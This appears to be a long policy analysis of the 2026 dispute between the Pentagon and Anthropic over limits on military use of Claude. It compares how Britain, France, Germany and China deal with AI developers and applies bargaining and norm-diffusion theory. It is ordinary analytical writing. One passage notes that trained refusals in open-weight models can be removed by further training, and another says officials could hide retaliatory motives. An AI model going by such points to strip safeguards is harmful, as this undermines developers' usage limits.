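Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon could buy a different model, end the contract or insist on an all-lawful-uses clause in the next contract. It could not use § 3252 without some reason to suspect covert sabotage. Officials also could not respond to the company's criticism of them by banning it from unrelated agencies or frightening off its private customers.

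Under Katsas's ruling, if it stands, the Pentagon could also exclude the developer from its supply chain, including subcontracts. It could cite the model's refusals as manipulation and the disputed clause as evidence that those refusals might interfere with military work, without having to show bad faith. If the Pentagon claimed urgency, the developer might not get a hearing beforehand. The heads of other agencies have the same power over their own purchases, but each would have to make separate findings.

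The answer is less clear if the developer relies only on a contractual limit and trains no refusals into the model. Katsas emphasized the restrictions that Anthropic "encodes" into Claude, so this developer could argue that it manipulates nothing. The Pentagon could reply, much as it argued about Anthropic, that a company with such strong objections might train them into the next version.

Officials can also learn from the two cases how to leave less evidence of retaliation. Much of the evidence Lin cited came from Trump's and Hegseth's online posts and from Michael's complaints about the press. If an administration issued a formal § 4713 order, cited only the disputed clause and said nothing in public, the next developer would have far less evidence, even if the motive was the same.

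## How do governments outside the United States bargain?

The U.S. government could take the measures it did against Anthropic because it was a very large customer and had jurisdiction over the company. Few other governments are in that position. Britain gets the best models from American companies. France and Germany fund their own suppliers, and China has several developers and broad legal power over them. Any of these governments can also download an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) and run it without the developer's consent. How much a developer's refusal harms a government depends mostly on which of these alternatives it has.

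### Britain's memoranda

In 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding with three American developers. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came first, followed by the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) in July and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the party to its memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

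| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Main subjects | Public services, safety research, data on how people use AI | Public services, data centres, sharing of safety information | Public services, tools for scientists, early access for safety testers |
| Defence | No mention | A possible area of joint work | No mention, but covers national cyber resilience |
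| Legally binding | No | No | No |
| Duration | None stated | None stated | 36 months |

None of the memoranda obliges anyone to buy or sell a model, and all three leave later procurement decisions open. The parties mostly promise to "explore" things. Only OpenAI's memorandum mentions defence, in a list of fields where the two sides "may" develop "sovereign solutions". It doesn't address what British forces could do with a model, who would monitor them or what would happen after a breach.

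The Ministry of Defence, not DSIT, buys for the armed forces, and it could get a model through a contractor on terms that never become public. The work that followed the Anthropic memorandum was civilian. Anthropic is helping to build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK. The assistant will start by helping people look for jobs.

Britain does get information. Google promises the UK AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, "priority technical access" to its own. The access is valuable to a government that trains no frontier models, but Google can withdraw it without breaking a contract. Australia signed a similar statement of intent with Anthropic. The Australian Government (2026) published it on 1 April, four weeks after the Pentagon's designation took effect. The designation evidently did not stop a close American ally from working with Anthropic on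 civilian projects.

Under the memoranda, either side can refuse without legal consequences. The practical consequences would be greater for Britain if its forces had come to depend on a particular model. A foreign supplier can cut off a military customer, as happened in 2025 when Microsoft stopped providing some services to an Israeli unit.

Britain has begun paying to reduce that dependence. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite on 2 December. The contract is meant to let the armed forces switch between models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use Arondite's platform. Another company, Doubleword, will get £2 million to run open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure.

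Emil Michael also wanted redundancy, but sought it by getting every vendor to accept the same terms. Britain uses its contracts to pursue redundancy through engineering, without changing each vendor's terms. That works only if a comparable model is available on terms Britain can accept. If the best models were all American and their terms all excluded the same use, being able to swap them would not help much.

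### France and Mistral

On 8 January 2026, the day before Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into Pentagon contracts, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris developer. They had signed a cooperation protocol in March 2025. The agreement runs for three years and its value is undisclosed, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reports that it covers all the armed forces and several public bodies. One of those bodies is the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. Mistral will fine-tune models on defence data and deploy them on French infrastructure.

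The ministry has not published the contract, so the best clues to permitted uses are Mistral's standard documents. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits content related to "weapons development, military and warfare", but it does not apply to open-source models or to products on a customer's own infrastructure. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers to follow the policy when they use Mistral's servers. The ban therefore does not cover an army that runs the model itself, whereas Anthropic's limits still applied when Claude ran on government networks.

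Mistral AI's (2026) standard terms for customers who host its products allow Mistral, or an auditor it chooses, to check a customer's compliance once a year with ten business days' notice. The customer must give access to its premises and computers. The audit seems designed to catch unpaid use, since the listed remedies are extra fees and the destruction of unauthorised copies. The terms mention the usage policy only for audio products, such as voice cloning. France may well have negotiated the audit away, because few defence ministries would let a software vendor search a classified network.

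Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in May that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business," according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argued that a defence ministry has "considerably more legitimacy" to make such decisions than a supplier. The Pentagon makes essentially the same argument about accountability. The only choice Mensch kept for the company was whom to work with. Mistral's military customers at the time were France, Singapore and Luxembourg.

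Army Recognition expected the French army to use Mistral's tools mainly for staff work, such as translating manuals and summarising reports. By October the known uses went further and included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotic military unit (Thierry, 2026, *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*). Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) also mentions robotics and embedded systems, meaning software that runs inside a device. Since 2021 France's declared policy has rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but allowed partial autonomy under human command. The state set this limit itself, and nothing public shows that the contract includes it.

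If Mistral refused a use, it would risk 10 to 15 percent of its revenue and its standing as the national supplier. France would keep the models already on its servers but lose future ones. GenIAl, the ministry's own platform for chat, translation and summaries, is a partial substitute. It runs open-weight models and had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. The procurement agency is also rewriting its contract clauses to require open systems that can take AI from start-ups and from the ministry's own AI agency, as La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026) reports. A 2023 law also lets the government requisition companies' goods and services in an emergency.

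Backing a national supplier can make it harder for a government to win shared funding. France failed to get European money for Arcadia, a command-and-control programme involving Mistral and the defence companies Thales and Safran. The shortlisted bidders included around ten manufacturers from several countries, and the French project was judged too French for the time being, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

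### Germany and Helsing

Helsing, a Munich company, sells weapons that use AI. It is not a frontier developer, but its contract shows what a European parliament asked for when it bought military AI. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved initial orders with Helsing and its rival Stark Defence for drones that explode on their targets. dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) reports that the orders totaled €540 million.

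The Bundestag's budget committee capped each drone contract at €1 billion and required new approval for anything above that (Table.Media, *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits*, 2026). Under the ministry's original plan, Helsing's contract could have grown to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion (DroneXL, 2026). The committee also imposed reporting requirements. The ministry wanted an "innovation clause" to keep the drones technically current (Table.Media, *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date*, 2026).

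These conditions concern money and upkeep, not permitted uses. A contract for attack drones could not sensibly ban lethal use, but it could limit how much the drone may decide for itself. No such clause is public. Helsing says that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions with its HX-2 drone, but that describes the product and does not by itself bind the army. The company also says it serves democracies, which, like Mensch's position, limits who the customers are rather than what they do.

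Germany could fairly easily manage without Helsing if the company refused. It also has Stark, and the committee approved another purchase of such drones on 15 April, according to Janes. The committee can also block these contracts by withholding money, which gives the legislature a direct say in them. Congress had no comparable role in the talks between Michael and Amodei.

### What can a Chinese developer refuse?

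Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, obliges all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilisation. Developers also need regulators' approval to offer a chatbot to the public, so officials can pressure them without citing either law.

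Neither law generally requires companies to supply the military. It is unclear whether adapting a model to coordinate drones would count as intelligence work, and the mobilisation law is not meant for peacetime purchases. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) normally buys through published tenders, and many companies presumably bid because they want the business. But a Chinese developer that refused would have little chance of publicly criticising or suing the government, as Anthropic did in the United States.

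Tenders are the strongest public evidence of what the PLA wants from language models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen tenders from PLA bodies that year mentioning models from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer, and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The tenders do not show whether anyone delivered the products. The seller may also not have been DeepSeek, because any contractor can download its weights and build a product around them.

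The public evidence that DeepSeek itself helps the military is weaker. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that the company had willingly helped, and that procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers mentioned it more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the count. Even if it is right, mentions in procurement records do not show that DeepSeek sold anything to the PLA or its suppliers. The official may have had intelligence they could not share, but outsiders cannot check it.

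Other evidence concerns prototypes and research. In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Norinco and the researchers both had reasons to make the technology sound impressive, and neither claim shows that any military unit uses it in the field.

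DeepSeek's earlier licence prohibited use of its models "for military use in any way", a broader ban than either of Anthropic's red lines. In January 2025 the company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict use. There is no public evidence that it did this for the PLA, and the MIT licence is popular with software developers because it is so permissive. But the change meant that the PLA no longer needed permission to use the model. The state's legal powers matter more where the PLA wants something unpublished, such as the developer's engineers, its users' data or a model it has kept closed.

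Openly helping the Chinese military can also hurt a Chinese company, because the US may label it a "Chinese military company", as it did with Hesai. A developer that publishes its model weights and leaves military work to contractors can avoid both refusing its own government and signing a contract that the US could cite as grounds for that label.

### What a licence can still do

A licence gives permission to use a model on certain conditions. If a user breaks them, the developer can end the permission and sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement, although courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see a breach or stop the model from running. It also cannot rely on trained refusals, since anyone with the weights can remove those refusals with further training.

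The licence for Meta's Llama models constrains customers who follow its terms, but not a military that ignores them. The standard terms prohibit customers from using the models, or allowing others to use them, for purposes related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Microsoft repeats the ban to customers who use Llama on its Azure cloud. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an older Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT for military questions. Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and against its policy, but it had no practical way to do more.

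Three days later Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the exception to allies, among them Britain, France and Germany. The report on ChatBIT may have affected the timing, but Meta is unlikely to have arranged all those partnerships in three days.

Lockheed Martin had reason to want Meta's permission, but the Chinese researchers went ahead without it. A licence works best against companies that have legal departments and assets a court can reach, as most Western defence contractors do. It can also pass limits down a chain of suppliers, as Microsoft's terms do, so an exception from Meta may not help a contractor whose cloud provider still has the old ban in its own terms.

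A developer's legal remedies are weaker against a government. If a US agency infringed Meta's copyright, the company could claim money in the Court of Federal Claims but could not get a court order to stop the infringement. Meta would have no realistic remedy against the PLA. A developer's real chance to refuse is before it publishes the weights. Afterwards, it can only withhold support or keep its next model closed. A government that relies on the published model loses little at first, though it may fall behind as closed models improve.

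### Has any other government taken up "all lawful uses"?

No government outside the United States is publicly known to have adopted or rejected an all-lawful-uses clause. Britain's memoranda contain no such clause, and France has not published its contract. The known conditions on Germany's drones don't show whether it accepted or rejected one. China's laws let the state demand help, which is different from a contract term that a supplier can decline.

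Mistral comes closest in practice, because its standard terms for customers who host its models set almost no limits on use. Mensch's remarks in an interview also suggest this. But neither the standard terms nor the interview shows what France signed.

Rosen (2026) argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that companies like Anthropic have used their policies to make up for missing public institutions. Europe has had no similar public dispute, perhaps because its institutions are better, its suppliers have not tried to set limits, or any disagreement has stayed private.

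A clause allowing "all lawful uses" would permit different things in different countries. The European Convention on Human Rights binds Britain, France and Germany, and its court has ruled against parts of Britain's bulk interception of communications. All three, unlike the United States, have also ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. A developer worried mainly about gaps in American surveillance law could therefore consistently accept the clause from an ally and refuse it from the Pentagon. A developer worried that its model is too unreliable to choose targets would object in every country.

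## Who has the stronger bargaining position?

A government or a developer can hold out for better terms only if it can accept having no deal. Bargaining theory therefore starts with each side's best alternative to an agreement. Neither side will accept a deal worse than what it could get elsewhere. In February 2026 the Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers. Both also expected to negotiate later with others who would know how this negotiation had ended.

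### What each side could fall back on

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract itself. The July 2025 award was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year on average. That is at most 0.7% of the company's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which the news aggregator Particle News puts at roughly $14 billion in February. Sales through partners added to the award, but civilian customers clearly brought in far more.

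Hegseth's threats were dangerous because they targeted those other customers. Read literally, his ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors covered Amazon, which supplies the company with computing power. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records Anthropic's fear of losing "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue if the penalties stood in full. Judge Lin restored much of the company's alternative to a deal by blocking most of the penalties on 26 March.

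The Pentagon could turn to Google, OpenAI and xAI, but some officials did not think they were as good as Anthropic. At the height of the dispute, a defence official said the talks with Anthropic were continuing only because "these guys are that good", according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

### Why a small clause can sink a deal

Suppose a preferred model is worth 100 to the buyer, in whatever units it uses to compare suppliers. The developer insists on a limit that reduces that value by 5. The best rival model comes without limits and is worth 90. The preferred model is still worth 95 with the limit, so the buyer should accept it.

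But suppose the buyer also uses models from three other vendors. If those vendors see the buyer give way, each may demand its own limit, leaving the buyer worse off by 3.

| Vendors that copy the limit | Value of accepting | Value of walking away | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 − 5 = 95 | 90 | Accept |
| One | 95 − 3 = 92 | 90 | Accept |
| Two | 95 − 6 = 89 | 90 | Walk away |
| Three | 95 − 9 = 86 | 90 | Walk away |

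With three imitators, the precedent lowers the deal's value to the buyer by 9, while the clause itself lowers it by only 5. The buyer would refuse even a clause that lowered the value by 2, because accepting would be worth 100 − 2 − 9 = 89, less than the 90 it gets by refusing. That refusal would be hard to understand from the clause alone. The buyer may also refuse the original clause without being certain of imitation. If it thinks all three vendors will follow with probability *p*, and otherwise none will, accepting that clause is worth 95 − 9*p*, which falls below 90 once *p* exceeds 5/9, or about 56%.

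The argument depends on the concession *causing* the new demands. If the other vendors would ask for their limits anyway, the buyer loses 9 whatever it does. Accepting then leaves it with 86 and walking away leaves it with 81, so it should accept. The buyer also loses less by conceding in secret, because other vendors cannot demand the same concession if they never hear about it. This could be why Michael was still trading drafts with Amodei after Hegseth had publicly called the matter closed, though Michael may just have wanted to keep Claude.

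The Pentagon might object that 5 is far too low. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael said Anthropic's terms forbid using its software for weapons development and "battlefield management applications", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If the buyer loses 15 from the limits, it should walk away even if precedent didn't matter. But Michael's description fits the longer list of restrictions he inherited better than the two that Anthropic says it insisted on at the end.

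### Both sides tied their own hands

The buyer in the example would accept any limit costing less than 10 if nobody copied it, and the developer might settle for less than it first asked. That leaves a range of possible deals, and each side hopes the other will give way. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can do better in this situation by giving up the freedom to back down. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he quotes his own statement that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

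Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January bound Michael in this way, intentionally or not. Anthropic bound itself publicly, saying in its response to Hegseth's post that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two red lines. The statement had force because Anthropic could not retreat from it without losing credibility with its employees and customers.

Schelling's tactic works best when one side commits first and the other learns of it before making its own commitment. If both commit to incompatible positions, they can lose a deal that both would have preferred to no deal. This may be what happened in the last week of February, but the commitments were not equally strong. Hegseth could change his own memorandum at any time, so Anthropic had some reason to doubt that it was final.

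### Who believes a costly threat?

Punishing a supplier also hurts the buyer. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it gave up a model that Hegseth had praised. A developer might reasonably doubt that officials would carry out a threat to punish it.

The economist Reinhard Selten examined this problem in 1978 with a story about a chain store. The chain has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor earns 1 from some other business. If the competitor enters and the chain shares the market, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war instead, both earn nothing.

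Selten showed that if everyone is rational and knows the payoffs, the chain cannot deter the other 19 competitors by fighting the first. In the last town no competitors remain to deter, so the chain will share the market. The 19th competitor can work this out, so it knows that fighting it would not deter the 20th. The chain therefore shares in the 19th town too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The result is known as a paradox because fighting early to deter the rest seems sensible and most people expect the chain to do it. Selten himself found deterrence the more convincing strategy.

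David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) and a paper by Milgrom and Roberts (1982) in the same journal issue resolved the paradox by making the competitors slightly unsure of the chain's motives. If there is a small chance that the chain prefers price wars, even an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on, because the first time it shares a market it reveals that it is ordinary.

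Kreps and Wilson worked out how small the chance of a truly aggressive chain can be and still deter competitors. In their version, a competitor gains *b* (a number between 0 and 1) if it enters and the chain gives way, loses 1 − *b* if the chain fights, and gets 0 if it stays out. The last competitor stays out only if it thinks the chance of a truly aggressive chain is greater than *b*. When *n* competitors have yet to decide, a chance greater than *b*ⁿ is enough to deter the next one.

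If the Pentagon is the chain, then Google, OpenAI and xAI are the three competitors still to come after Anthropic, and "entering" means insisting on a limit. When *b* is one half, the last of the three would give way only if it thought the chance that the Pentagon prefers a fight was above one half, but the first would give way if it thought that chance was above one in eight. After watching the Pentagon designate Anthropic, a vendor could easily have put the chance above one in eight. The designation could therefore have been worthwhile for the Pentagon even if losing Claude hurt it more than Anthropic's two limits would have.

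Unlike the chain store, Michael was dealing with all four developers at once, and there was no final round because contracts come up for renewal. Anthropic also had a reputation to protect. If it had dropped its red lines under threat, other governments would have learned that threats work on it. Both sides therefore had reason to hold firm for the sake of later negotiations, as the chain store does, which makes a damaging fight more likely.

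### Did the Pentagon have a substitute?

When Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, he implied that the Pentagon could get comparable models without limits. Within days, OpenAI cast doubt on whether those models would come without limits. It wrote that its own red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, were "generally shared by several other frontier labs". The two statements can both be true if the other developers had these concerns but had not pressed them on the Pentagon. In that case, the Pentagon had good reason to fear that other developers would follow Anthropic's example, because they already wanted similar limits.

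OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the break showed that the Pentagon had a willing replacement, but OpenAI still had months of technical work to do before it could fill that role. OpenAI said it had previously stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. In the example, the buyer should want to avoid that request, because it turns one concession into several. The Pentagon signed anyway, which makes sense if its lawyers thought OpenAI's wording would barely restrict the Pentagon, since they would be the first to interpret it. Extending the same terms to other developers would then do it little harm.

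The company also asked the government to try to settle with Anthropic and told officials that it opposed the designation. This is harder to explain as simply an attempt to take a rival's customer. The company may have feared the same treatment or wanted to reassure its own employees.

The Pentagon could replace Claude, but this was hard to do quickly. The best evidence is how long the removal took. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Claude within 180 days, by about 1 September. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by 15 June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. In July the department's lawyer expected it to finish by 30 September, seven months after the break.

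Delay of this kind reduces the value of walking away. If switching lowers the rival's value to the buyer from 90 to 84, the buyer should accept the limit even with three imitators, because accepting is worth 86. Hegseth and Trump limited this loss by requiring Anthropic to help with the phase-out, which Amodei had already offered to do. By offering, he gave up the leverage of a sudden exit, although using it would have confirmed the Pentagon's worst fears about relying on his company.

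### Anthropic's business after the break

The designation hurt Anthropic at first. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with what it described in court as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic tried to reassure customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer was still warning federal contractors in November that relying on Anthropic's models exposed them to legal risk and disruption.

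Yet Anthropic's total annualized sales, which stood at about $9 billion when 2025 ended, had passed $65 billion by July 2026, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. It cautions that such figures are not audited full-year revenue, and that Anthropic may count some sales through cloud partners more generously than its competitors do. On 19 November the company listed its shares on Nasdaq, raising $81.3 billion, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

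The shares rose from an offer price of $83 to close at $97.17 on the first day. They had fallen to around $87 in premarket trading the next morning, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. New shares often lose part of their first gains, so his remark may have had little effect on the price.

Anthropic's public standing is harder to measure. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, Harris and Cho describe both caution among contractors and a surge in public adoption of Claude. Some people may well have signed up because they admired the company's refusal, but the surge may also have had other causes. By published estimates, annualized revenue had already risen by more than half between the end of 2025 and February, and Anthropic went on to release more capable models.

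Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. This could be true even though its revenue more than quadrupled, because revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. The growth shows that Anthropic could afford to refuse. A developer with weaker demand or greater dependence on military sales might not survive the same treatment.

### Mythos and the agencies that wanted it

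On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to around 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand.

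Within days the White House was discussing how agencies might use the model. The Energy and Treasury departments wanted to find weak points in the electric grid and the financial system. "Every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic, one administration official told Axios. Another accused the company of using "fear tactics" to win over officials. The two red lines barely restrict civilian departments, which have no weapons to automate and little reason to profile crowds. In the terms of the example, these departments could have a model worth 100 while giving up almost nothing.

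The Pentagon was divided. On 19 April, two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, and one of them said its use was spreading within the department. Ten days later Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation.

In May the *New York Times* described a contract that would let the NSA keep using Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had personally approved it. The draft left out "any lawful use" and barred the model from processing Americans' data. If that is accurate, a Pentagon agency was about to accept a stricter limit on surveillance than the one Hegseth had refused, since Anthropic's own red line covered only *mass* surveillance. The White House reportedly wanted to use the contract as a template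 for other companies.

That would have badly damaged the Pentagon's reputation for never conceding. But the presidential memorandum of 5 June sent the opposite signal. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also interprets the memorandum as an order to drop such companies. The conflicting signals made it hard for other developers to tell what consequences they would face for refusing.

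A week later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to a newer version, Mythos 5, and a related model, Fable 5, and the company suspended both (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). The restrictions also hurt the government, because parts of the NSA could no longer use Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

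### Requests from other governments

Britain had access to Mythos through its AI Security Institute, and by mid-April Anthropic was preparing to offer the model to British banks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. Canada's finance minister planned to raise the subject with his counterparts. The Next Web reported that in late April Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not realistically test their defences without it. The central bank's president, Joachim Nagel, wanted all institutions to have the model, partly to keep competition fair, according to Retail Banker International.

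European Commission officials were due to request access to Anthropic's Mythos model in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Particle News reported that Anthropic told them it would have to consult the US administration before sharing the model with foreign governments. The scarcity of Mythos therefore gave bargaining power to Washington as well as to Anthropic. After the June suspension, Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never felt what it was like to "face the kill switch".

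### How long does a lead last?

Scarce capability can reverse the result in the example. If the preferred model is worth 110 instead of 100, the buyer gets 96 by accepting the limit and all three imitations, which beats the rival's 90. If the rival later improves to more than 96, the buyer should walk away again.

OpenAI was close behind Anthropic. It shared a specialised cyber model with EU authorities days before the EU found itself without Mythos, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. In June, Anthropic argued that competitors' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that had alarmed officials about Fable 5. Its argument covered only those particular flaws, but a company that plays down its model's danger this way also makes the model sound easier to replace.

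For the NSA, the scarcity came partly from hardware. According to The Decoder's summary, intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks, but Mythos could run on older ones. The White House has approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to a vote in Congress. Once the agencies have them, Anthropic will lose that advantage even if no competitor improves its models.

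A lead that lasts only months gives a developer little time to negotiate. The Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated for about five months without agreeing on a contract, and the department needed roughly seven months to replace Claude. A developer would have to get its terms signed before competitors caught up, then defend them at renewal without that lead. Agencies that urgently needed Mythos and had little need for the uses Anthropic prohibited could not easily resist the company's terms. The Pentagon's leaders were able to wait, and they kept the designation in place even while European officials were asking for the model.

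## When does one company's refusal become a norm?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but its refusal did not oblige competitors to do the same. A refusal begins as a **policy**, a rule that one company sets for itself and can change at will. If several companies keep the same rule, it is a **common practice**, though each may have its own reasons. OpenAI stayed out of classified work until 2026 because it thought its safeguards were not ready, which implied nothing about what xAI should do. A **norm** adds a shared expectation. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A developer that breaks a norm can expect disapproval even if it has broken no law or contract.

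A policy, a practice and a norm can look the same from outside while everyone complies. Three tests help to tell them apart:

- **Adoption.** Do other companies take up the rule, including some that gain nothing by it?
- **Justification.** Do those who break it feel they have to explain themselves? The US explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as a sign that it recognised an emerging norm against them.
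- **Incentives.** Does the rule survive when keeping it becomes expensive?

None of these is conclusive alone. For example, a company may explain itself only to calm its customers, though if they need calming, that is some evidence of a norm.

### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink, who studied states, divide a norm's life into three stages. In the first, *emergence*, committed people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others, usually through an organisation. If they win over a critical mass, a *cascade* begins, in which others adopt the norm because they want to belong or to be well thought of. In the last stage, *internalisation*, people stop debating the norm. It took more than 80 years, until 1930, for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, and some 48 more adopted it in the next 20. Cascades rarely start before about a third of states have adopted the norm, and many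 norms never get that far.

With four developers, Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of a "critical" state is more useful than the fraction of a third, which comes to between one and two companies. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. When a government needs only one good model, every developer able to supply one is critical, because a single willing seller can make a refusal by all the others ineffective.

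A norm's content may also affect how easily it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink report evidence that norms spread best when they are clear and when they protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause, though they note that other scholars disagree. If this evidence holds, a limit on autonomous weapons should spread more easily than a limit on surveillance, because the harm from analysing someone's data is slower and harder to trace.

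### Four developers with different thresholds

Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has a good theory of why tipping happens. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already proposed a simple mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter.

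Suppose four developers will refuse a government's terms once 0, 1, 2 and 3 others, respectively, have refused. Let *F*(*k*) be the number of developers whose threshold is *k* or less. If *k* developers have refused, *F*(*k*) will have refused after the next round, and the process stops when *F*(*k*) = *k*. The table shows how many have refused after each round, first with these thresholds and then with the second developer's threshold raised from 1 to 2.

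| Round | Thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 | Thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

Making one developer slightly more cautious reduces the number of refusals from four to one. Someone who saw only the results would probably conclude that the developers in the first industry were principled and that the lone refuser in the second was eccentric, an inference Granovetter warns against. Hegseth invited the same inference when he told Anthropic that no other vendor had raised its concerns. In the case shown in the right-hand column, the other vendors would stay silent even if most of them were worried.

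Anything that makes refusing more or less attractive can change a developer's threshold. A penalty like the one Anthropic received could raise the second developer's threshold from 1 to 2, and a threat by its best engineers to leave could lower it again. The second industry would also reach full refusal if any one of the other three developers refused for its own reasons, because two refusals are enough to bring in the rest. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individuals' behavior can make a group less sensitive to small differences of this kind. With only four developers, though, there are few chances for a random refusal to bring in the others.

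The developers could instead agree to refuse together, so that none has to go first, but in the US this would risk violating antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the government paid them more. Developers could respond that they are not asking for money, and the Court has protected some political boycotts. Their lawyers would probably still advise against relying on that defense.

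Granovetter's simple model leaves out two possibilities that matter here. Its actors can only say yes or no, but a developer can sign with partial limits, as OpenAI did. They also never drop out after joining, but Google did.

### Google and Project Maven

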